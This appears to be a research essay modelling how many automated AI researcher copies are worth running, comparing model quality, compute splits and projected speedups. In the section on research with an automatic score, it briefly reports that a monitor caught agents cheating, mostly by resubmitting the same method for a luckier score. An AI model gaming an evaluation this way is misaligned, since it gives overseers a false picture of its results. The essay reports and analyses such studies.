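OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at about a fifth of the cost. If so, Sol could be the better choice for running automated researchers. On the least favourable assumptions in the table, Sol is the better choice only if it trails Astra by less than about four months of progress, which is a 2.2-fold gap in effective compute. The rule of thumb implies a much larger gap, 25-fold, for a model a fifth of the size.

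"Close" is hard to convert into months, though, because two models can score similarly on a set of tests and still differ a lot in how well they choose experiments.

The price is also only a rough guide to compute, which c is meant to measure, because OpenAI's profit margin may differ between the two models. If Sol actually needs a third of Astra's compute, the lag that copies can make up for at q = 2 falls from four months to three. The claim may also refer to the price per token, and Sol might use more tokens than Astra to reach the same conclusion. Using twice as many would reduce c to 2.5 and the lag to a little over two months.

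Long tasks can shrink the saving further, because a smaller model may not have a smaller KV cache. On Dean's figures, a model with a fifth of the parameters produces only about 1.5 times as many tokens per chip. With c = 1.5, the tolerable lag at q = 2 is about one month. A developer that wants cheap researchers for long projects would have to shrink the cache as well as the model.

### A frontier model that gets smaller

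The *AI 2027* forecast mostly avoids this tradeoff by assuming that the best model becomes cheaper. Dean expects the most intelligent model to shrink from around 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion by the end of 2027, while its ability rises from that of a median human researcher to far beyond any human. In the forecast, AI researchers improve algorithms so quickly that a much smaller model can match and then surpass the one from the start of the year.

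But the company could apply the new methods to a large model too. By the rule of thumb, a 10-trillion-parameter model would need 25 times the training compute of the 2-trillion one. Each copy would cost about five times as much to run, but it would be worth 625 copies of the smaller model at q = 2 and about 39 even at q = 1.14. On inference cost alone, the company should still prefer the larger model.

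The compute needed for training could explain why it doesn't. In Dean's forecast, the company starts no large pre-training runs in 2027 and cuts the share of compute for all training from 40% in 2026 to 20% by the end of 2027. The forecast also describes algorithms as approaching the limits of intelligence by then, in which case a larger model would add little and q would be close to zero. This is hard to reconcile with *Takeoff Forecast*, where gains in quality account for the entire rise in the research multiplier from 25 to 2,000 between August and December. Both could be right if quality stopped improving just after December, but that would be a coincidence.

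Dean expects companies to run a range of smaller models alongside the newest version of the largest one, but simplifies the calculation by using one size at a time. The forecast gives 2 trillion as both the size of the most intelligent model and the average size of all models in use. The two can't be equal if many of the models in use are smaller.

### Small models with many attempts

Experiments on inference give some evidence about whether quantity can replace quality. Wu et al. (2024) and Snell et al. (2024) found that small models could outperform larger ones using the same amount of arithmetic. The small model made many attempts, and a procedure such as majority voting picked the final answer. Sadhukhan et al. (2025) found that counts of arithmetic overstate this advantage because they leave out the time chips spend moving data from memory.

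Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, included that time in their comparison. They gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a broad knowledge and reasoning test to two versions of the open model Llama 3.1, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They tried four ways of spending more compute on each question:

- In self-consistency, the model answers many times and the most common answer wins.
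- In self-refinement, the model criticises and revises its own answer.
- In debate, several copies revise their answers after reading one another's.
- In mixture-of-agents, several copies draft answers and later copies combine the drafts.

They found that a single pass through the large model can be a more efficient use of compute than many passes through the small one. This fits the break-even rule. The small model has about nine times fewer parameters, so c is about 9. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, their training compute differs by the same factor, so c equals d and the larger model should win whenever q is above 1. The result doesn't show how far above 1 q might be, and multiple-choice questions are very different from research.

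Extra compute did help the large model, which answered 64.3% of the questions correctly on its own. With up to 20 times the compute, self-consistency raised this to 68.7%, debate to 70.0% and mixture-of-agents to 71.4%, but self-refinement lowered its accuracy. Accuracy in debates rose with up to four copies of the model and fell when Wunderlich and colleagues added more, another sign that adding copies can stop helping very early.

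The gains depended on how hard the questions were. The extra compute raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions, and from 8.4% to 17.4% on questions that the model usually got wrong. On the hard questions, 20 attempts could achieve much more if someone could tell which answer was right. If the model had an 8.4% chance per attempt on every hard question, 20 independent attempts would include a correct answer 83% of the time. The true figure would be lower because some questions are much harder than others, but much of the potential gain may still have been lost in choosing among the answers.

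This choice is easier in programming contests because tests can identify a correct program. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compared making many independent attempts at a contest problem with running an agent that keeps refining its work, both on a fixed budget. Independent attempts did better for every model and difficulty level. Agents often spent much of the budget on unproductive revisions. According to the paper, this result is limited to self-contained problems, and agents should remain useful in software engineering, where they have to interact with a larger system.

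### AlphaEvolve's mix of models

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, is closer to research (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A language model receives some of the best programs found so far, with their scores, and proposes changes to the code. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program, a database stores the results, and the cycle repeats. The method works only for problems where a program can do the scoring.

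AlphaEvolve uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas quickly and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to supply occasional better ones, which can move the search forward a long way. Novikov and colleagues compared this mix with a single small model on the problem of multiplying matrices in fewer steps, and the small model did significantly worse over the same compute budget. They did not report a run with only the stronger model, so the test does not show whether Flash's extra ideas were worth more than additional ideas from Pro.

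FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, relied much more on quantity than AlphaEvolve. It used small models, needed millions of samples and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and benefits from better models. It also works on whole files of code instead of single short functions, so better models are only one possible reason for the difference.

A later study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), compared cheap and expensive models more directly. It used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. On one fairly simple problem, it tested a strong model against a much smaller model that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The smaller model needed about twice as many calls to do as well, so if the calls were of similar length, it was between 7 and 15 times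 as cost-effective. It also beat the best published result for a few dollars.

On a harder problem, about geometric objects called Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. The saving per token was the same, but Georgiev and colleagues did not see the cheap model catch up at any number of calls. They also report that the ratio of calls tends to grow with difficulty. So the same pair of models can have very different values of q on different problems.

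Some runs did better when they occasionally used a cheaper model than when they used only the strongest ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's ideas, though worse on average, added variety. If so, a few copies of a cheaper model add more to a mixed group than their average quality implies.

Open models show a similar pattern. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares the best results of a 30-billion-parameter model with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 models on five packing problems, where the goal is to fit shapes into the smallest possible space or to fit the largest possible shapes into a given space. The small model did slightly better on two problems that involved packing circles into a square. It did worse on the other three, and the gap was largest when packing 11 hexagons into a larger one. The comparison covers only the best solutions found, so it doesn't show which model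 was more cost-efficient.

#### When checking costs more than thinking

The break-even rule assumes that a cheaper model makes the whole attempt cheaper, but evaluation also costs money. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. In the mathematical study, evaluation time grew in proportion to the number of calls, so a model that needed twice as many calls also needed twice as much evaluation time.

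The quality of an idea matters more when the idea is expensive to test. Suppose getting an idea from the frontier model costs 1 unit and evaluating it costs another. A model at one-fifth the price reduces the total cost of an attempt from 2 units to 1.2, so the budget covers only 1.7 times as many attempts. Even a free model would only double the number.

### Why a single exchange rate breaks down

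We can calculate how the value of a better model changes with task difficulty. Suppose a checker recognises every correct solution, attempts are independent, and the frontier model has ten times the effective compute of the cheaper one. The table shows how many attempts by the cheaper model would match one attempt by the frontier model, using invented success rates.

| Task | Frontier model succeeds | Cheaper model succeeds | Cheap attempts to match one frontier attempt | Implied q |
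|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 70% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.1% | 105 | 2.0 |
| Beyond the cheaper model | 1% | 0% | no number is enough | none |

A model that costs a fifth as much is the better choice for the routine task but worse for all the others. Under a fixed q, some finite number of copies is always enough, so a fixed q cannot describe the last row. Davidson defended converting quality into headcount on the grounds that most of the growth would come from better models, not literal copies. That defence does not help a developer deciding how many literal copies of a weaker model to run.

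A success rate near zero can also be hard to measure. If a model fails 1,000 times in a row, its true success rate might be 0.1% or zero. A few thousand more attempts would probably produce at least one success if the rate is 0.1%, but would be wasted if it is zero.

Cheaper models can still solve a difficult task if they can build on partial progress. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to improve the program that searched for faster matrix multiplication. Suppose each change had a 10% chance of success. A model that had to get all 15 right in one attempt would succeed once in 10^15 tries. If an evaluator recognised each good change and the search kept it, the model would need about 150 tries in total. An automatic score therefore lets many cheap attempts build on each other, as well as identifying the best final result. They can do so only if the intermediate steps improve the score,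 which an important new idea may not do at first.

### Research with an automatic score

AI research has problems with automatic scores too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with users' mistakes to flatter them, in small language models. Public tests measured each behaviour. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read what the others had tried, proposed a method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result and checked that the model had not lost much general ability.

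Across all runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods. The best ones reduced all ten behaviours and also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. By our arithmetic, running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding training costs, while a human idea cost up to $1,200. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison of ability. The comparison mainly shows how much a cheap researcher can gain from many quick attempts and a reliable score.

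Choosing the best of many attempts also rewards luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores contained random errors, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and used unseen tests to check that the gains were real. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. A larger population of cheap researchers would produce more lucky scores as well as more good methods, so the developer would need more accurate tests.

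Communication between the copies seemed to help. On one of the ten behaviours, copies that could read one another's results in a shared forum closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 17.1% for copies without the forum. Chen and colleagues ran each setup only once, so the difference could be partly chance.

Claude Sonnet 5 also created training data to improve a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that scored slightly higher than Sonnet on an index of general capability. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best raised the Opus model's score on a set of simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This shows that a somewhat weaker researcher can do useful work on a frontier model. No stronger model attempted the task, so we can't tell from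 this result how many copies of Sonnet would equal a better researcher.

### Research without one

Agents did much worse when no program could score the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers and asked people who had written those papers to grade the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time.

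The agents did all the engineering. They also reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, and wrote papers about their weak negative results. The human authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

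More compute would probably not have saved these papers, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A cheaper model would have increased the unspent share. The rule c > d^q assumes that a developer can spend the savings on useful work, which these agents could not do even with their existing budget.

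The agents had some ability to recognise bad work. They could ask a separate copy of the model to review their drafts, and it never accepted one in about fifteen rounds of revision. Its criticisms included many of the points that the human authors later made, but it listed the serious problems alongside minor ones. The agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that it is unclear how good the strict reviewer was. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

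A developer could instead run many cheap agents and keep the best paper. If each agent had a 5% chance of producing an acceptable paper, 14 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. If each attempt cost a fifth as much as one by the frontier model, all 14 would cost about as much as three frontier attempts. But an expert would have to read all 14 papers, and grading a paper in depth can take days. The cheap inference would therefore require a large amount of the skilled human labour that automation was supposed to replace.

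Automated reviewers would reduce that cost but let through some bad papers. In the following invented example, the frontier model writes 10 papers, 20% of them good, and the cheaper model writes 50 for the same budget, 5% of them good. The reviewer accepts 90% of good papers and 10% of bad ones.

| | Frontier model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 10 | 50 |
| Good papers written | 2.0 | 2.5 |
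| Good papers accepted | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| Bad papers accepted | 0.8 | 4.75 |
| Share of accepted papers that are good | 69% | 32% |

The cheaper model produces more good papers, but a developer that relies on the accepted ones would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. Whether that matters depends on how quickly later work exposes the errors. A bad training method may fail on its first large run, while a false conclusion about safety could go undetected for much longer.

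*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research is especially vulnerable to this problem. Many of its tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so automated research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Adding copies would not help if they all make and approve the same mistakes. A better researcher could make fewer such errors, but the people who rely on the work might be unable to tell whether it had.

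Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. Their graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. The newest models may also do better. But Claude Opus 4.8 did the main work in both this study and the scored experiments, so the contrast between their results does not come from using a weaker model. Much of it comes from the type of task and the quality of the feedback.

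### Using cheap copies where they are enough

A developer can try the cheaper model first and call the frontier model only when the cheaper one fails. If the cheaper model costs 1/c as much and succeeds with probability p, the average cost, as a fraction of the cost of using the frontier model alone, is 1/c + (1 − p). This saves money whenever p is above 1/c. If the cheaper model costs a fifth as much, it has to succeed more than 20% of the time to save money, and a 60% success rate cuts the total cost by 40%. This assumes that checking is free and that the frontier model can finish whatever the cheaper one could not.

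The required success rate is even lower for very small models. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) cites an estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can be 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. With savings that large, a small model would be worth trying first if it succeeded on more than 3% to 10% of tasks. The paper also cites evidence that small models are catching up on coding and tool use, especially for narrow, repetitive tasks.

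Much of the engineering in AI research could fit this arrangement, since programs can often check whether code runs and whether it is faster than before. Choosing a research direction and deciding what a failed experiment means are poor candidates, because a cheap copy may not notice that it has failed, and so may not pass the task on. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research rather than improving well-defined scores. Until that is measured, we cannot tell how much of a developer's research the cheaper model could take over.

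## How experiment compute limits the useful number of researchers

A developer must divide its research chips between running copies of an automated researcher and running their experiments, so each extra copy leaves less compute for experiments. Eth and Davidson list this constraint as one of the two main obstacles to a self-sustaining acceleration, because fixed compute limits how many experiments can run in parallel. They think workarounds are plausible.

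### The split in AI 2027

Dean forecasts how the leading company would use its compute and calls this part of the forecast a best guess. We calculated the last column.

| Period | Running AI researchers | Experiments | Researchers' share of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| 2026 | 4% | 6% | 40% |
| First quarter of 2027 | 6% | 14% | 30% |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 6% | 35% | 15% |

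The company takes the extra compute for experiments mainly from training runs and customers. Dean keeps the share for researchers at 6% because a higher share would give the company plenty of research labour but too few experiments.

In the fourth quarter of 2027, each of the 600,000 copies has experiment compute equal to about 9 Nvidia H100 chips. An employee in 2024 had about 10, if the company had the 1,000 employees Dean assumes. But at Dean's conversion rate, the copies think about 32 times as fast as people, so by our arithmetic they have 37 times less experiment compute than the 2024 employee for the same amount of thinking.

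### The best split under Cobb–Douglas

Suppose a share x of the research chips runs copies of a given model at a given speed, and the rest run experiments. The headcount is then proportional to x. Under the formula for the initial speedup, where λ applies only to headcount, the pace of progress is proportional to:

x^(λα) × (1 − x)^(1−α)

This is highest when:

x = λα / (λα + 1 − α)

At Davidson and Houlden's medians of α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the developer should use 37.5% of its research chips to run researchers. The best share rises to 50% if λ also applies to experiments, as in their main equations, or if the developer can use wider groups of chips to turn extra inference compute into speed without losing output.

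Dean's 15% for late 2027 is well below either figure, but moving to 37.5% would speed up progress by only 13%. The company would have 2.6 times as many copies and 27% less experiment compute. Using too large a share for researchers slows progress more. A developer that used 90% of its research chips to run researchers would have 2.4 times as many copies as at the best split but make progress about half as fast.

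The best split of compute between running researchers and running experiments does not depend on how many copies a chip can run. If better software let each chip run ten times as many copies, then with the same split, each copy would have a tenth as much experiment compute as before. This follows from the Cobb–Douglas form, in which a given percentage increase in labour always raises output by the same percentage.

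### Evidence for the labour share

One way to estimate α is from how research budgets are divided. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a research budget split between people and machines, including AI. If the research team splits the budget as well as possible, making the machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by 1% times their share of spending, or 0.3% if that share is 30%. By the same reasoning, α would equal labour's share of research spending.

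*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a labour share of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending in US data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts compute's share of AI research at about two-thirds, which leaves about one-third for labour. With compute fixed, a labour share of one-third divides the returns to software research by about three, which brings them below 1.

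Much of this gap could come from what counts as research compute. On Dean's figures, OpenAI spent $5.4 billion on compute in 2024, including 4%, or $216 million, on experiments. If 1,000 employees cost $500,000 each, labour would make up 70% of research spending. If training runs also count as research because the company learns from them, labour's share falls to 17%. The pay figure is invented, but any plausible figure would leave a large difference between the two shares.

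#### Asking researchers about less compute

Kokotajlo and Lifland ran informal polls on how compute affects the pace of research. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of the compute. Their median answer was 0.6 times their current pace, or 40% slower, and their answers ranged from 0.2 to 1. With α = 0.5, a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress by 68%.

The poll's median implies α = 0.78, but Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the median to 0.4 times the current pace, which implies α = 0.60, because safety research needs less compute than frontier research. For a thirtyfold cut they estimated 0.22 times, close to the 0.18 that α = 0.5 would give. Their forecast is therefore fairly consistent with Davidson and Houlden's, but only because they adjusted the poll's median by judgement.

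Interviews with five current or former employees of frontier AI companies suggest a lower α. The interviewer asked what would happen if each person at the company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace of AI progress, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to estimate the effect on software alone, since about half of current progress comes from training compute. If λ is 0.6, the resulting tenfold software speedup implies α = 0.42, and the full range of answers, doubled in the same way, gives a range of 0.20 to 0.68.

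The next table shows the best split for each estimate, using λ = 0.6 on headcount only.

| Basis | α | Best share of research chips for running researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Poll of six safety researchers | 0.78 | 68% |
| US research and development spending | 0.70 | 58% |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted figure | 0.60 | 48% |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.50 | 38% |
| Interviews with five employees | 0.42 | 31% |
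| *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* | 0.33 | 23% |
| Value that would make Dean's late-2027 split the best | 0.22 | 15% |

### When labour is a poor substitute for experiments

Under Cobb–Douglas, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. Economists use a more general formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), to drop that assumption. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, it is:

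research input = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1 / (1 − ρ) and measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and even unlimited labour cannot raise the pace above a fixed ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a ceiling of about 30 times the current pace at ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83). We calculated the following speedups with experiment compute fixed and no further discount on the research input.

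| Increase in labour | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 10× | 2.0× |
| 1,000,000× | 1,000× | 24× | 2.0× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32× | 2.0× |

Doubling labour would multiply the pace by 1.41, 1.40 or 1.33 in the three cases, so the effect of a small increase in labour is a poor guide to the ceiling. At σ = 0.5, nearly all of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase. Returns to extra copies diminish even faster than the table suggests, because at λ = 0.6 a thousandfold increase in labour takes 100,000 times as many copies.

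The poll of safety researchers gives some evidence that researchers and compute are complements. The respondents expected ten times more compute to speed them up by a factor of only 1.18. Under Cobb–Douglas, their answer for ten times less compute would imply a factor of 1.67. A CES curve through both answers has σ of about 0.63 and a ceiling of about 38 times the current pace. The ceiling would be lower for people whose work relies more on compute, and six answers are too few for a precise estimate.

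When AI labour and experiment compute are complements, the developer should use a smaller share of its chips to run researchers as AI labour becomes cheaper, because experiments become relatively scarcer. Dean's split between researchers and experiments moves in this direction during 2027.

#### Getting more from each experiment

Labour can still help by making better use of the available chips. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, a company that gave its best team all its research chips instead of a fifth would speed that team up by only about 1.5 times today, because many chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With almost instant coding, the team could go about five times as fast. More researchers could also check experiments for bugs, stop failing runs early, and do more work that needs little compute, such as theory. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate that 30 times as many researchers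 would triple the pace (with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6 times) is based on gains like these.

Choosing better experiments can have a larger effect. The AI Futures Project's model multiplies experiment throughput by research taste, so a ceiling on throughput does not limit the gains from taste. In a model that counts taste as extra labour inside the CES formula, the ceiling limits those gains too. Two forecasters could therefore agree on σ, the elasticity of substitution, and still disagree about whether better AI researchers would keep speeding up progress.

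### Estimates from AI companies

Epoch AI, in a post quoted by Forethought, said it knew of no good estimate of how strongly labour and experiments complement each other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

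Their method assumes that companies keep research costs as low as possible. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company should use more compute per employee, and the size of the shift gives σ. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute and compute per employee rises 2%, σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu tried two versions of the research formula. One combines labour with total research compute. The other replaces total research compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, which they calculate by dividing research compute by training compute. Each of these experiments needs more compute as models grow.

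| Version | Labour and total research compute | Labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimates have opposite implications. A σ of 2.58 means labour can easily replace compute. The other estimate, −0.10, is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean extra labour adds nothing without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu conclude that if σ is below 1, software progress can accelerate explosively on its own only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider implausible.

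Neither estimate is strong evidence. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, the first estimate falls below 1, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar. They also had to impute many wages from sources such as job postings, and their headcounts include staff who do no research.

The second estimate has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. By our reading, the estimate depends only on whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when wages rose relative to compute prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research compute to training compute has changed much.

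### Are experiments near the frontier the scarce input?

The choice between the two versions matters because total compute has grown much more than the number of near-frontier experiments. Compute for AI research has increased more than ten-million-fold since 2012. If total compute were the right input and σ were 0.83, we calculate that a company with today's staff and 2012's compute would make progress about 380,000 times more slowly. This seems too extreme, which is evidence against such a strong limit on total compute. A limit on near-frontier experiments could still be this strong, because their number may hardly have grown.

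A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* defended such a limit with a thought experiment. Extra compute would probably have stopped helping companies if they could never run an experiment larger than those of 2012. Small models may also be too weak to test some ideas. The commenter doubted that researchers could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2 (2019). Another commenter added that many published ideas help small models but fail in large ones, and guessed that developers test new training methods at scales within a factor of 100 of the final one.

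By Dean's figures, this limit could be severe. In the fourth quarter of 2027, the company has about 1.4 × 10^28 operations for experiments, less than the 2 × 10^28 it used to train its largest model. It could run about 70 experiments that each use 1% of that training compute, or one for every 8,600 copies, so most copies would have to work on something else.

As a remedy, Greenblatt proposed aiming for smaller training runs. With a target of about 10^25 operations, the same budget would allow 140,000 experiments at 1% of the target scale, or one for every four copies. A company that improved its algorithms 20 times as fast as today would need about two and a half months to recover the four years or so of algorithmic progress it gave up. However, the 20-fold speedup assumes that lessons from small runs are enough to keep progress going, which is disputed.

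Greenblatt also pointed out that a strict version of the objection would make almost all past algorithmic progress irrelevant to future models. Transformers and mixture-of-experts models have remained useful as training runs have grown. The other side accepted that such gains accumulate, but expected each new gain to need more resources.

We think experimenting on smaller models could relieve much of the compute shortage when researchers are improving the efficiency of known methods. This helps less with abilities that appear only in large models, because experiments on small models cannot test them, however many are run.

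### When human work is the limit

Extra copies can also be useless when people still have to do some of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a simple forecasting model in February 2026 in which the number of copies has no effect. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* assumes that AI never automates all of AI research, and that AI does its own tasks fast enough never to hold up the people doing the rest.

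If AI automates a share f of the tasks, people can put 1 / (1 − f) times as much labour into each of the others. The model's equation for the pace of software improvement is:

pace = (human labour / (1 − f))^a × compute^z × software^(−β)

a and z measure the returns to labour and compute, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Automating half of the tasks doubles the labour on the rest. Running more copies adds nothing to this, but a better model can raise f by automating more tasks.

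The exponent a plays the same role as p, since it already includes the losses from parallel work. METR assumes that a + z is between 0.8 and 1, and that a makes up 12% to 35% of that sum. Doubling labour would then raise the pace by 7% to 27%, compared with 23% at Davidson and Houlden's medians. Even 99% automation, which multiplies labour by 100, would raise the pace only 1.6- to 5-fold with compute and software fixed. In most of METR's simulations, research output still grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, partly because compute keeps growing.

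That growth in compute also makes the labour share less important to METR's dates than it is in a forecast with fixed compute. METR uses Cobb–Douglas partly because it expects the effective ratio of labour to compute to change only 10- to 100-fold over the period. With equal weights and the AI Futures Project's median ρ of −0.15, 100 times the labour would raise the pace 6.8-fold, compared with 10-fold under Cobb–Douglas. The choice of function matters much more for a sudden thousandfold or millionfold increase in labour.

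#### When copies are scarce

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also assumes that some tasks always remain for people, but does not assume that AI labour is abundant. In its model, progress depends on the share of tasks AI can do and on how much work AI can do with a fixed amount of inference compute. Software progress can keep accelerating by itself only if both improve fast enough.

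Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return that must exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency is the tighter limit in 80%. So the supply of AI labour is probably the tighter limit in Tadepalli's model, whereas METR's model treats it as unlimited.

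We can use his formula to see when more copies stop helping much. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, the value he uses. If AI supplies 10 times as much labour as the human staff, research capacity is 4.3 times what the staff could achieve alone. This rises to 5.5 times with 100 times as much labour, and 5.8 times with 1,000 times as much. The ceiling is 5.9 times, compared with 2 times in METR's model, which allows no substitution between tasks.

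Neither model determines how many copies a developer should run. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so the useful number could be lower than his formula suggests. METR's model includes experiment compute but assumes that AI labour is plentiful, so it can't show any benefit from more copies. If AI eventually automates every task, human work will no longer be the limit, and the main constraint will be how compute is split between running copies and running experiments.

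### What large numbers of agents have achieved

Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026. Under Davidson and Houlden's definition of full automation, a company with 1,000 human researchers would have the same number of automated researchers. Yet in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

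This is consistent with Davidson and Houlden's projected speedup of 15, which is for copies that think 30 times as fast as people and can do every part of the job. If 30,000 agents matched 1,000 human researchers in ability and speed, the formula would predict a speedup of about 2.8. A smaller speedup could mean that the agents cannot do all the necessary tasks, that they lack experiments to run, or that large groups work together less efficiently than λ = 0.6 implies. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the number of agents alone.

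Growth in code output is also a poor guide to the pace of research. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* estimates that researchers who produce eight times as much code become about 2.8 times as productive, because coding is only part of their work. (σ describes substitution between coding and other work.) If research labour rises by that factor and experiment compute stays fixed, the speedup is 1.7 at α = 0.5, less than a doubling, and just over 2 at α = 0.7. If Anthropic's code output has grown about eightfold, the system card's finding would therefore count slightly against a labour share as high as 0.7.

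## How far projected speedups move when the exchange rates change

A projected speedup consists of an initial jump in pace when automated researchers start work and a later acceleration or slowdown as they improve their own software. The initial jump depends mainly on the labour share α and the parallel exponent λ, while the later change in pace depends much more on the quality exchange rate q.

### The initial speedup

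In Davidson and Houlden's definition of full automation, headcount and speed both rise 30-fold. Their formula for the initial speedup then reduces to 30 to the power α(1 + λ). We calculated it for a range of values:

| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.3 | 3.8× | 5.1× | 7.7× |
| α = 0.5 | 9.1× | 15× | 30× |
| α = 0.7 | 22× | 45× | 117× |

The labour share α affects the speedup more than λ does because α discounts both speed and headcount, while λ discounts only headcount. At α = 0.5, raising λ from 0.3 to 1 roughly triples the speedup. At λ = 0.6, raising α from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies it by almost nine, and the evidence on α doesn't rule out either value.

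q plays no part in the table, because these automated researchers are only as good as the average employee they replace. It would matter if the company's first automated researchers were better than that. With ten times more effective compute behind them, the speedup of 15 would become 60 at q = 2 and 33 at q = 1.14.

The formula is one of several methods that Davidson and Houlden compare:

| Method | Speedup in software progress |
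|---|---|
| Interviews with five AI company employees, asked for the total effect | 10× |
| The same interviews, adding up separate sources of speedup | 28× |
| Poll of researchers about working with less compute | 21× |
| *AI 2027*'s list of savings from a superhuman coder | 5× |
| Formula with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 | 15× |

The first two figures come from the same five people, so the way the interviewer asked the question changed the answer almost threefold. The list of savings also gave 417× for a superhuman AI researcher, but that system is better than the ones in the definition. *AI 2027* itself settled on 25×.

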